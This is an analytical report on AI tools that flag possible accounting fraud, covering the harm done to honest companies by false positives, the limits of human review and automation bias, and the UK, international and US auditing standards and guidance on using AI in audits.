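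Later in 2019, Wirecard raised €1.4 billion by selling bonds, including €900 million in a deal arranged by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of the cash it had reported probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. The market had valued it at about €13 billion earlier that month.

An earlier warning could not have saved the whole €13 billion, because much of that value was never real. Shareholders who sold in time would also have passed their losses on to the buyers. The €1.4 billion is a better measure of the cost of silence, because lenders provided it after the accusations became public but before any official confirmed them. They might have waited if BaFin had said it was examining Wirecard's own accounts.

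The Wirecard case does not justify publishing supervisors' flags. Wirecard had a high M-score, but so do many honest, fast-growing companies. BaFin already had detailed allegations supported by documents, which are much stronger evidence than a score. It erred by using its powers against the accusers before it had properly checked the accounts. If Wirecard had been honest, a thorough private inquiry in 2019 would have done it far less harm than a public accusation.

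### Accusations that never pass through a supervisor

Anyone can calculate a company's M-score and publish it online, and financial data websites do so for thousands of named companies. The fast-growing company in the earlier example would appear on such a site as a likely manipulator, although the model's estimate of the chance is only about 6%. No analyst will have looked for an innocent explanation, and there is no official case to close. The label can stay up until the next annual accounts come out, and a bank's credit officer may see it in the meantime.

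Outsiders can also look for signs of a secret investigation. If someone requests the SEC's documents on Fennick and the SEC refuses because releasing them could interfere with law enforcement, the refusal is a clue. Blackburne and colleagues mention a study that used their data to confirm that such refusals predict active investigations. A data vendor could request documents on every listed company and sell the list of refusals, even though the SEC never meant to name anyone.

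Academics have less reason to name companies, because their results usually concern averages. Wen and Guo did not name the factory with 12 production lines, so readers could weigh the evidence against it without harming the business. When researchers name examples, they mostly choose companies already well known for fraud, such as Enron. This is safe for them, but it can make a score look more reliable than it is, because it leaves out honest companies with equally bad scores.

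Short sellers have the opposite incentive, because they profit if an accusation pushes the share price down. That profit pays for investigations that nobody else would fund, and short sellers were among the first to accuse Wirecard. But they can also make money from a false accusation if they take their profit before the company responds.

In July 2018, an anonymous article on an investment website claimed that Farmland Partners, a US company that owns farms, was inflating its revenue through loans to tenants connected with it and might become insolvent. The shares fell 39% in a day. The company sued. In 2021, nearly three years after the article, its author, who had bet against the shares, admitted that it contained false claims and agreed to pay the company several times what he had earned from the trade. This came too late to help shareholders who had sold on the first day.

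## Whether human review catches wrong flags

No official checked the accusation against Farmland Partners before it reached investors. A supervisor's flag, by contrast, must first pass an analyst's review, and supervisors rely heavily on this review when they defend their use of AI.

Analysts have to close the wrong flags and keep the right ones. In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, a tool flagged 291 companies, about 248 of them honest. If analysts close 80% of the wrong flags and keep 90% of the right ones, about 89 companies go on to an inquiry, and 44% of them have broken the rules, compared with 15% of the original 291. If analysts close only 10% of the wrong flags, the share that has broken the rules rises only to 16%, even if they keep every right flag. An honest company therefore learns very little from a promise that a person looks at every flag.

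### The trial with 14 analysts

Wen and Guo tested CMID, their AI-washing tool, on 14 analysts from two provincial securities bureaus in China. They registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned analysts to use either standard tools alone or standard tools plus CMID's evidence reports. Analysts with the reports caught 28.3 percentage points more of the real cases and finished each review 43.1% faster. False positives did not differ significantly between the groups.

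That last result matters most to an honest company, but it is the weakest of the three. A trial this small can reliably detect only a large difference. The paper gives neither group's false positive rate, so this example uses assumed numbers. Suppose each group had seven analysts, those without CMID wrongly accused 20% of the honest companies on average, and individual analysts' rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference between the two group averages would then have a standard error of 5.3 points (10 × √(2/7)) and would be statistically significant only above about 12 points. If the reports raised the rate from 20% to 30%, the trial would miss the increase about six times in ten. Among 248 honest companies, that increase would mean about 25 more wrongful inquiries.

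Wen and Guo also don't report how many cases the analysts read, or how many of those CMID had flagged wrongly. If the trial included few wrong flags, an analyst who simply agreed with the tool would have looked very accurate. They do report that 92.9% of the analysts who received the reports rated them useful, which is puzzling because that figure fits 13 people out of 14 and no smaller group. Perhaps every analyst worked both with and without the reports, in which case the trial was probably more sensitive than the calculation suggests, but still small.

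In the trial of FinGround, the tool that checks statements against filings, the 24 analysts overrode the tool at a steady rate of 5.8% to 6.3% over four weeks. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that the analysts were not tiring of its alerts. But the trial's false positive rate of 6.1% comes from the analysts' own corrections, so any false alarm they accepted would have counted as correct.

### Michigan's 62,784 fraud findings

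Michigan's unemployment agency unintentionally ran a much larger test, though it involved individuals claiming benefits rather than firms, and technology older than today's language models. From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS searched for people who had obtained benefits by fraud. It often issued the fraud finding itself, and in other cases passed the file to an investigator. The agency later reviewed the findings.

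| Review | Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial review, 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The well-known 93% figure, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from the partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind it, and the Associated Press (2017) confirms that the computer alone decided those cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures, and its 85% is a better figure than 93% to compare with 44%.

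The whole gap between 85% and 44% can't be attributed to investigators' review, because the cases that reached them may have been different from the start. Staff had also been in contact with the claimants, according to an agency announcement, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. The reversed accusations of fraud were still wrong, and investigators had reviewed and upheld almost 10,000 of them.

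Many of these mistakes happened because the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count of 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement, 72% of which involved this averaging. For example, a worker might earn $975 a week for eight weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the other five weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $7,800 for the quarter, which averages $600 a week over 13 weeks, so the worker seems to have earned money in every week of unemployment.

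An investigator who accepted the average would have found nothing in the file to contradict the accusation. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Another 15% of the reversals followed new information from the claimant, and 7.5% followed information that arrived after the original decision. A supervisor could make the same error with Fennick if a tool assumes that mower sales should be spread evenly over the year. An analyst who assumes the same will find the year-end shipments just as suspicious. The contract for the spring promotion would show that both are wrong, but someone has to ask for it.

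The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A settlement for the people affected came nearly nine years after the events, according to the Ford School (2024) at the University of Michigan. A listed company can usually afford to answer an accusation much sooner. Michigan law now requires human verification of any fraud finding, but the 22,589 cases with an investigator already had some form of that safeguard.

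### When people follow a machine that is wrong

Michigan's investigators were applying their agency's own rule. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, test what people do when the error is easy to see.

In one such test, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The page listed which of the five answers were right, so a teacher could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the proposed mark too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too generous. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and the rest that an AI had.

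When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI grader ended up further from the fair mark than those who believed it came from a colleague. The difference was 22% in the researchers' regression and 14% in the raw averages (1.59 points off against 1.39). When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. A wrong flag is also a harsh error, so the effect appeared in the direction that would harm an honest company. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, and a financial supervisor's data team may well fit that description. However, each teacher marked only one exercise, and no pupil's grade depended on it.

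Reviewers who reject a lot of an AI's advice may still fail to pick out the bad advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with help from an AI. The professionals followed its advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

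Medicine has the most experiments on whether people catch an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to move their estimate across a 25% threshold. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. Time pressure did not make the new mistakes more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

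Studies with language models found similar results. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and much of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its assessment before or after making their own, but did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

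These results may overstate the danger for career analysts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by working faster, or gave people tasks outside their own jobs. Where experts did their normal work, the effect was much weaker or absent. The radiologists are an exception, since reading mammograms is their normal work. However, the AI that misled them was invented for the experiment.

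### Auditors who trust AI too little

Auditors often trust evidence from AI systems too little. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) reports that auditors in early experiments gave less weight to evidence against a client's figures if they believed an AI system had supplied it.

A newer study, *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026), suggests one reason, based on two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Before starting an audit case, some wrote about their weakest professional skill and others about their strongest. In the case, a client's managers had proposed an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts future income into a value today. A specialist warned about the rate in every version of the case, and the versions differed only in the specialist's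 reliance on AI (Illinois CPA Society, 2026). Auditors who had written about their weak points were more likely to largely disregard the AI-supported warning. Many named data analytics and IT among those weak points. Ignoring the warning leaves more of the managers' inflated value in the accounts.

An auditor's general distrust of AI gives an honest company little protection from a wrong flag, because it doesn't depend on whether the flag is right. That distrust can also disappear when the work gets harder. *Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (Gies Business, 2025) reports that when a task is hard to predict, auditors rely more on algorithms that keep learning. Errors are also hard to spot in such tasks.

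Auditors' habit of doubting AI may not carry over to supervisors. Doubting the AI spares an auditor an argument with a client, but a supervisor's analyst has more to fear from dismissing a flag on a company that becomes the next Wirecard than from passing on a wrong flag, because the public may never see the harm a wrong flag does. Companies may not challenge flags much either. In an experiment on the value of a patent, managers at companies that use AI moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when it came from an AI system instead of a person, according to the Wisconsin School of Business.

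### Ben Green's objection

If reviewers are this unreliable, a rule that requires human review could do harm. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for such oversight. He found that they rarely cite evidence that people can do what the rules ask. He also argues that the rules make agencies feel safe using inaccurate algorithms they would otherwise hesitate to use, because a person has the final say, and that this person takes the blame when something goes wrong.

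Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective faced discipline, yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose the software more responsible than the detective. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also warns against making scapegoats of reviewers, since the causes of failure are often outside their control. In the same way, a financial supervisor could buy a tool whose flags are correct 15% of the time, give its analysts too little time to check them, and then discipline one of them over a wrongful inquiry.

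Green wants an agency to justify the tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned review works, and then to obtain public approval. He doesn't want to remove people from decisions.

Others are more hopeful about human reviewers. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. But the same article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. It proposes compulsory tests of human oversight, which is similar to Green's proposal. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also accepts much of the criticism but still calls human oversight a necessary safeguard.

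Green calls oversight a nearly impossible task because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff do, then ask the staff to correct them. A better reply for supervisors is that a tool that cuts 5,000 companies to 291 is only meant to narrow the list. It doesn't have to assess Fennick more accurately than an analyst, who can obtain documents that the tool never had. This reply fails if the analyst sees only the score and a summary of the reasons for it, so whether Green is right about a particular supervisor depends on how that supervisor organises the review.

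### Designing a review that can disagree

Analysts could write down a provisional view of a company's accounts before they see the score. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) and Green both cite experiments in which deciding first improved people's use of advice. This helps only partly, because the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had also made their own estimates first. If the queue contains only flagged companies, analysts also know the tool flagged a company before they open its file. Mixing in unflagged companies, perhaps one for every two flagged ones, would hide which ones the tool flagged. If the supervisor picks the unflagged companies at random, their files also help to show what the tool misses.

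The file should include evidence against the flag. For Fennick, that might be a press release about the retail chain's order. A persuasive explanation of the flag is no substitute for this evidence, and may make reviewers more likely to accept a wrong flag. In *On humans and AI*, a study of financial reporting, participants followed a model's advice when it came with an explanation and tended to discount it otherwise. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easier than doing the task alone. An exact page reference makes checking easier in this way, but three fluent paragraphs may not. If the software finds nothing in the company's favour, it should list where it searched, since search tools often miss relevant passages.

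A second reviewer helps much only if the two work separately. Suppose each reviewer passes 30% of wrong flags, and a company gets a letter only if both agree. If their judgements are independent, 9% of wrong flags get through. In practice the share would be higher, because some cases mislead both reviewers. If the second reviewer reads the first one's conclusion and goes along with it nine times in ten, 27% get through. Requiring two independent reviewers to agree also loses more of the right flags. If each keeps 90% of them, both keep only 81%. An AI agent used as the second reviewer can also be influenced by an earlier conclusion. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false claim from an earlier screening step could change an AI judge's verdict even though the judge could inspect the evidence.

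Requiring written reasons can also discourage reviewers from correcting wrong flags. Green mentions agencies that require a justification and a manager's approval when staff override an algorithm, which makes it easier to agree with the algorithm. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the agreements. An analyst who sends Fennick's case forward would then have to write as much as one who closes it.

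A supervisor can measure whether all this works by planting old cases with known answers in the queue, after changing names and dates. The cases should include both real frauds and wrong flags that documents later disproved, because otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by always giving the same answer. Famous frauds are unsuitable because analysts would recognise them. If a team closes 30 of 40 planted wrong flags, the true rate at which it closes wrong flags is probably between 59% and 87%. That range is wide, but it is more informative on this question than Wen and Guo's trial.

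### How a caseload turns review into a formality

All of these measures take time, and the time available for each flag depends on the tool's threshold as well as on staffing. Suppose two analysts can each spend 120 hours on flags in the month after companies publish their accounts. The table uses the three thresholds from the earlier cost example.

| Threshold | Flags | Frauds among them | Time per flag |
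|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,038 | 48 | 14 minutes |
| Middle | 292 | 44 | 49 minutes |
| High | 80 | 30 | 3 hours |

Suppose an analyst can use published documents to explain half of the wrong flags in 30 minutes each. Another 30% take three hours each, because the analyst has to compare several years of sales with those of similar companies. Only the company can explain the last 20%. For simplicity, assume that analysts never close a correct flag.

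At the high threshold, the analysts have time for the full check, and ten honest companies receive a letter. At the middle threshold, if they divide their time evenly, they only have time for the quick check, and 124 honest companies receive a letter. At the low threshold, they have 14 minutes per file, which is only enough time to read the tool's reasons and agree with them. A person still looks at every file, but all 990 honest companies receive a letter.

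Adding analyst time can be a much better remedy than raising the threshold. Moving the threshold from middle to high spares 114 honest companies an inquiry but misses 14 more frauds. At the earlier figures of $500,000 for a wrongful inquiry and $10 million for a missed fraud, that saves $57 million and costs $140 million. A full check at the middle threshold would take 566 hours, 326 more than the team has. At $80 an hour, the extra time would cost about $26,000 and spare 74 honest companies an inquiry. Even if a wrongful inquiry cost only $5,000, the extra time would save more than it cost.

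Faster software won't necessarily give analysts more time for each flag. If CMID's reports shorten each review by 43.1%, a supervisor can use the hours saved to check each company more carefully, or it can lower the threshold and send the same analysts more flags. A supervisor that measures success by flags cleared will be tempted to do the second. It could instead set a minimum time per flag and work out how many flags its staff can handle. The rest should wait until somebody has time to check them, and the companies should not be sent letters before then.

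## What audit regulators and standard setters ask of audit firms

A supervisor can largely decide how much work its analysts do on each flag, but an audit firm has less choice because it has to meet auditing standards. Standard setters wrote most of these standards before AI could do much audit work, and have only recently begun to explain how the standards apply to AI.

The FRC published guidance on AI in June 2025 and March 2026. The guidance isn't binding, and the FRC still assesses firms only against the standards. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that the human auditor is always accountable, including when using AI. Mark Babington, the FRC's head of regulatory standards, made the same point in Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*.

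### The FRC's journal-testing example

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) describes a fictional audit firm that builds an AI tool to search a listed retailer's journal entries for possible fraud. The firm considers a statistical model and a neural network, both of which look for entries that are unusual for that company. With either model, the auditor must be able to see which features made an entry stand out. For the neural network, the firm adds software that estimates which features these were but doesn't show how the network actually works.

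The firm also keeps some of its old rules, because the model finds only unusual entries. If a company regularly posts entries to the wrong account, those entries look normal. The tool combines the results of the rules with the model's score, so an entry that fails a single rule may not be flagged. In most cases the tool flags no more entries than the firm's previous method did.

The retailer's audit team then follows up the flagged entries. The tool flagged some because their amounts were unusual for their description and time of posting, but the team finds that the amounts are correct. It therefore checks whether the entries the tool compared them with are wrong. If 40 cleaning bills of about £200 each were mislabelled "shop repairs", for instance, three real repairs costing £9,000 each would look unusual. In the FRC's example, the team finds that the comparison entries have the wrong descriptions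 but record genuine transactions, and concludes that none of the entries is fraudulent.

Every fraud flag in the example is therefore a false positive, though one group of flags led the team to a bookkeeping error that the tool had missed. The team found the error because the firm's method requires auditors to understand why the model flagged an entry as unusual. This requirement also helps an honest company, because an auditor who knows the reason for a flag can ask for the document that would explain the entry.

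### What goes on the audit file

ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, requires a file that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could understand. For AI tools that perform audit procedures, the FRC suggests splitting the documentation between that file and the firm's central records. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of this documentation it can keep centrally.

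| Subject | On the audit file | Held centrally |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Short description, purpose and usually the version number | How it works in broad terms, how the firm developed it and why it chose the model |
| Suitability | Why the team considered it suitable, and how it checked the input data | The conditions for using it |
| Use | Changes to the settings, and the data or prompts entered | Staff training and guidance, including how to avoid automation bias |
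| Reliability | Evidence that the firm approved the tool for this audit | Tests, certification and how the tool explains its results |
| Results | How the team used the output to reach a judgement or plan more work | |

An audit team that checks all of a tool's output against the original sources can record less about the tool. A chatbot that answers questions about the firm's methods may not need a mention in the audit file.

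If the tool wrongly flags one of Fennick's entries, the file should show what the team did about it, but it need not show how often the tool is wrong. The FRC expects firms to keep central records of their tests and performance criteria, but does not specifically ask for a false positive rate. It also asks firms to document how a tool follows the UK government's five AI principles, which include fairness and "contestability and redress". The FRC gives no example of how a company would contest a flag.

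### Three risks of generative and agentic AI

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for the central teams that build an audit firm's tools. It covers only risks to audit quality, which it divides into three kinds.

The first is deficient output. A language model may invent or omit information, distort its meaning, reason badly or contradict itself. Poor input can also cause deficient output, such as when someone gives the model last year's memo with outdated facts. In an agentic system, a small error in one step can grow as later steps build on it.

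Auditors can also misuse output that is correct. Suppose a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises the relevant clauses. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract may not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

The third risk is a method that breaches auditing standards even when the tool works and the auditor follows the instructions. An AI tool can examine every transaction, but the evidence it provides about each one may be less conclusive than evidence from a traditional test of a small sample. A firm that overestimates the strength of the tool's evidence could drop other tests that it still needs.

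To reduce the risk of deficient output, the FRC recommends four kinds of measure:

- **Design:** The firm divides the task into manageable steps, chooses suitable models and sets rules for when the system must stop or ask a person.
- **Certification:** Before release, the firm tests the tool for a particular use, including on difficult and unusual cases.
- **Staff education and governance:** Auditors learn when and how to use the tool, and the firm may restrict them to approved prompts.
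- **Human in the loop:** A competent person reviews the results or, with an agentic tool, also oversees steps along the way.

Firms can compensate for relying less on one measure by relying more on another. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, central tests are less reliable for predicting how the tool will perform, so the review may need to be more thorough.

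The FRC also accepts that an imperfect tool can be better than a traditional test. Suppose one of a company's 2,000 sales contracts is fictitious. An auditor who checks 60 at random has a 3% chance of picking it. A tool that reads all 2,000 and recognises four out of five fictitious contracts has an 80% chance of flagging it. This comparison covers only the risk of missing a fictitious contract. If the tool also flagged 300 genuine contracts, the company would have to help explain them, and the FRC's framework does not account for that extra work.

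### Contract review, step by step

One of the FRC's two worked examples is a tool that chooses which contracts an auditor should test when checking revenue. The software splits the contracts into numbered passages, and a language model extracts those that may indicate risk, following a prompt that specialists wrote in advance. Some indicators are clear, such as a refund clause, a bonus or a very long term. Others need judgement, such as whether the customer takes control of the goods at once or over time, and the model assesses each with a separate prompt. Ordinary code then turns the results into a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract above a threshold.

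The FRC gives no weights or threshold. Suppose a refund clause scores three points, a bonus one, a long term one, and doubt about who controls the goods up to four, with a threshold of five. A Fennick contract that lets a distributor return unsold mowers might score three for the refund clause and three for doubt about control, for a total of six, so the auditor tests it. A contract with only a bonus and a long term scores two and isn't selected. But if the first contract says Fennick will "take back" stock and the model doesn't classify this as a refund clause, the contract scores only three and isn't selected either.

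The FRC identifies four places where the tool could go wrong. The prompt may specify the wrong passages, the model may miss passages or assess them incorrectly, and the weights or threshold may be unsuitable. The invented firm responds with all four kinds of measure. It designs the tool to separate extraction from assessment, requires the model to cite the passages it used, and gives the model accounting reference material. To certify the tool, the firm tests each prompt and then the whole tool on contracts from different industries, with different wording and some deliberate ambiguity. Auditors learn which contracts suit the tool and must use the prewritten prompts.

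Human review is light, and nobody has to check the score of each contract. The auditor considers whether the overall result fits with the team's knowledge of the company, and makes a decision when the model refers a case to them. This second safeguard works only if the model detects when its output is uncertain, and the FRC warns that language models can state wrong answers in confident language. The FRC considers the tool's accuracy in testing a good guide to its accuracy in use when nobody checks each contract. That is reasonable only if Fennick's contracts resemble those used in the tests.

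Before using the tool, the firm decides how much assurance it needs from this work, given its other tests of revenue, and then sets the threshold accordingly.

Even with a good sample, an audit can go wrong if the auditor tests the wrong feature of a contract, doesn't know which test to use, or assumes that the unflagged contracts are safe. The firm shows auditors which indicators raised each score so that they test the right feature, and trains them to avoid the other two mistakes. A wrong flag does Fennick little harm in this case, because the auditor only has to test one more contract.

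In the FRC's other example, a tool summarises board minutes, but the auditor still has to read them. The fictional firm in the example doubts that current models are consistent enough for the auditor to skip the reading, so the tool's main benefit is to direct the auditor's attention. The two examples show how much the human's role can vary when there is a "human in the loop".

### Binding standards and their dates

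UK auditors follow adapted versions of the standards issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Auditors of US-listed companies follow the PCAOB's standards. The table shows the status of the main standards in early December 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Status | First calendar-year accounts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB amendments to AS 1105 and AS 2301 | Technology-assisted analysis | Final; for years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 | 2026 |
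| ISA 240 (Revised) and its UK version | Fraud | Final; for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 | 2027 |
| ISA (UK) 250 and 270 (Revised) | Law-breaking and reports to authorities | Final; for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2027 | 2028 |
| ISA 500 | Audit evidence | 2009 version in force; revision proposed | |
| ISA 230 | Documentation | 2009 version in force | |

The PCAOB's amendments, adopted in June 2024, come closest to a binding rule on flags. Auditors who use criteria to select items for investigation must consider whether those items are misstatements, reveal a weak control or contradict the auditor's view of where the risks are. Managers' explanations can help, but the auditor needs evidence that the explanations are right. These requirements apply equally whether a simple filter or a neural network selects the items.

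The revised ISA 240 strengthens the assessment of fraud risks and requires auditors of publicly traded companies to report more openly on fraud. The FRC (2026) expects its UK version to create little work beyond the international requirements, because UK standards already contained most of the changes.

The evidence standard, ISA 500, is further behind. The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* still lists the changes to it as proposals. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) also reports that auditors don't know whether the standards' usual term, "automated tools and techniques", covers routine calculations in Excel.

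The IAASB is publishing four guides to AI tools and released the first in November 2026. The series adds no new requirements, according to *IAASB issues initial guidance on AI tools in audit quality management* (Umesh, 2026). The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, issued AI guidance for auditors in October, according to *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026).

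The PCAOB has not yet decided whether AI needs its own rules. It asked for comments on its agenda in June 2026, and the four largest audit firms urged it to start with guidance, according to Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in*. EY warned that premature rules could hold back useful innovation. The firms have an interest in avoiding new obligations, but they are right that the use of AI in audit is changing quickly. When the FRC reviewed the six largest UK firms in 2024, those firms used generative AI only for support such as chatbots. By November 2026, KPMG had run an AI-driven audit of a whole company. The disadvantage of guidance is that a firm can ignore it without penalty if its audits still meet the general standards.

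### From a flagged entry to a report

Suppose Fennick's financial controller posts an entry by hand at 9.40 pm on the last day of the year. The entry, described as "distributor adj", adds £600,000 to sales and to unpaid invoices. The audit tool flags it because it was posted late and the controller rarely records sales.

The audit team first checks that the software read the entry correctly. The team then asks the controller and the sales staff what happened, and compares their answers with orders, delivery notes and later payments. It may also write to the distributors, because Fennick's staff could have altered internal documents.

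Perhaps the invoicing system failed that afternoon and the controller entered 12 shipments together. If the documents support this explanation, the team records its reasons and closes the flag. If two of the shipments, worth £70,000, left the warehouse after the year end, the accounts contain a misstatement. Unless the misstatement is clearly trivial, the auditor must promptly tell the appropriate managers and ask them to correct it.

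The auditor must also consider whether somebody did it on purpose, since intent separates fraud from error. A wrong date on a delivery note could be a mistake. If a distributor says it never ordered the mowers, and the delivery notes show altered dates, the auditor has good reason to suspect fraud. The team must then reconsider any other evidence from the controller. The auditor does not have to decide whether a crime took place, which is a matter for a court.

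Under ISA 240, the auditor promptly reports suspected fraud to managers, normally at least one level above the people who seem to be involved, which here means the chief financial officer. If senior managers may be involved, the auditor reports to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. For a listed UK company, the auditor must also invite the company to investigate, and must inform the authorities if the company does not.

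Under US law, an auditor may have to report formally to the board if an illegal act has a material effect on the accounts and senior managers fail to deal with it properly. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC. If the auditor does not receive a copy of that notice in time, it must resign or send its own report to the SEC within another business day.

Auditors also owe their clients confidentiality, and can normally give information to outsiders only if the client agrees or the law requires or permits it. UK anti-money-laundering law sometimes requires it. An auditor who suspects that someone has gained from a crime, for example through a bonus paid on false profits, must tell their firm's reporting officer, who decides whether to report it to the National Crime Agency. The auditor must not then tip off the company. ICAS's *FRC updates UK auditing standards* lists this ban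 among the UK additions to the fraud standard.

The auditor may therefore have a duty to discuss a suspicion with Fennick's audit committee and a duty not to reveal that a report exists. The auditor can still ask for delivery notes, as in any audit, but may need legal advice before explaining why the notes matter.

The legal threshold for suspicion is low. In 2006 the English Court of Appeal described suspicion as thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist. A tool's flag alone should not be enough, because an entry can be unusual without any sign of a crime. If auditors reported every flag, honest companies would be the subject of secret reports that they could not correct. But an auditor who waits for proof could commit an offence by reporting too late. Following up flags quickly therefore protects both the company and the auditor.

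The duty to report may soon become clearer. The FRC's *Re-Consultation on ISA (UK) 250 (Revised) and ISA (UK) 270 (Revised)* proposed to clarify that the duty can arise from any area of an audit, and that an auditor may have to report to several authorities. The FRC published the final standards in October 2026. They replace a procedural approach with a risk-based one, according to *FRC revises two audit standards to tighten compliance checks* (Umesh, 2026).

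The FRC warned in November 2026 that sharing insights from AI with an audited company can threaten the auditor's independence (reported in Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*). Telling Fennick that its controls over manual entries are weak is a normal part of an audit. But if the auditor sent Fennick a list of suspicious entries every month, Fennick might come to rely on the list as one of its own controls, and the auditor would later have to judge its own work.

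### Work that the standards reserve for people

Auditing standards assume that people do the work. ISA 220, the international standard on managing an audit, defines the audit team as partners, staff and other individuals who perform procedures. An AI agent that matches invoices to payments performs a procedure but isn't an individual, so a person has to direct and review its work. If the agent matches invoices more accurately than junior staff do, repeating its work by hand adds cost and may introduce new mistakes. The IAASB, which sets the standard, has promised to remove "real or perceived" barriers to technology from its standards.

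Few people want to remove human oversight altogether. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) reports that participants considered it non-negotiable, even for more autonomous systems. According to *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026), the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, also thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job. The disagreement is easier to resolve if the standards distinguish between doing a step and being responsible for it. An auditor can be responsible for the result of matching 50,000 invoices without doing it by hand, but a person should decide whether the controller's explanation is believable before the firm reports a suspicion.

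The standards can also require too little use of technology. The IAASB notes in its catalogue that, without software, an auditor may struggle to gather enough evidence about a crypto-asset business or an online game. No standard explicitly requires auditors to consider whether they need such software.

### Smaller firms and bought-in tools

Large firms build more of their own tools, while small firms mostly buy them. Sellers often keep the technical details secret, which makes it hard for buyers to confirm that a tool works as intended. The IAASB has heard that some small firms avoid such tools because they fear regulators' scrutiny. The FRC allows a firm to rely partly on an independent assurance report about a tool, but the firm still has to judge whether the tool suits its audits.

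According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, eight audit firms had representatives in the group that developed the guidance. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, its data analytics lead Ian Pay calls much of the guidance useful. But he points out that it assumes teams of technology and methodology specialists that small firms don't have. Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board, wanted more advice on what to ask software vendors, since most AI in audits comes as a new feature in existing software.

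Clark also objects that the FRC gives automation bias only one paragraph. The FRC mentions it in several other places in the guidance, but mostly to tell auditors to be aware of it. His criticism is fair, because experiments suggest that people who know a machine makes errors often still fail to catch them.

### Whether firms measure the effect on audit quality

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms approve automated tools. None of the firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the popular tools, often to manage software licences. Only two listed a tool's limitations in the documents they used to certify it, and some older tools had never been formally certified. These findings come from 2024, and the firms were already planning to improve their monitoring.

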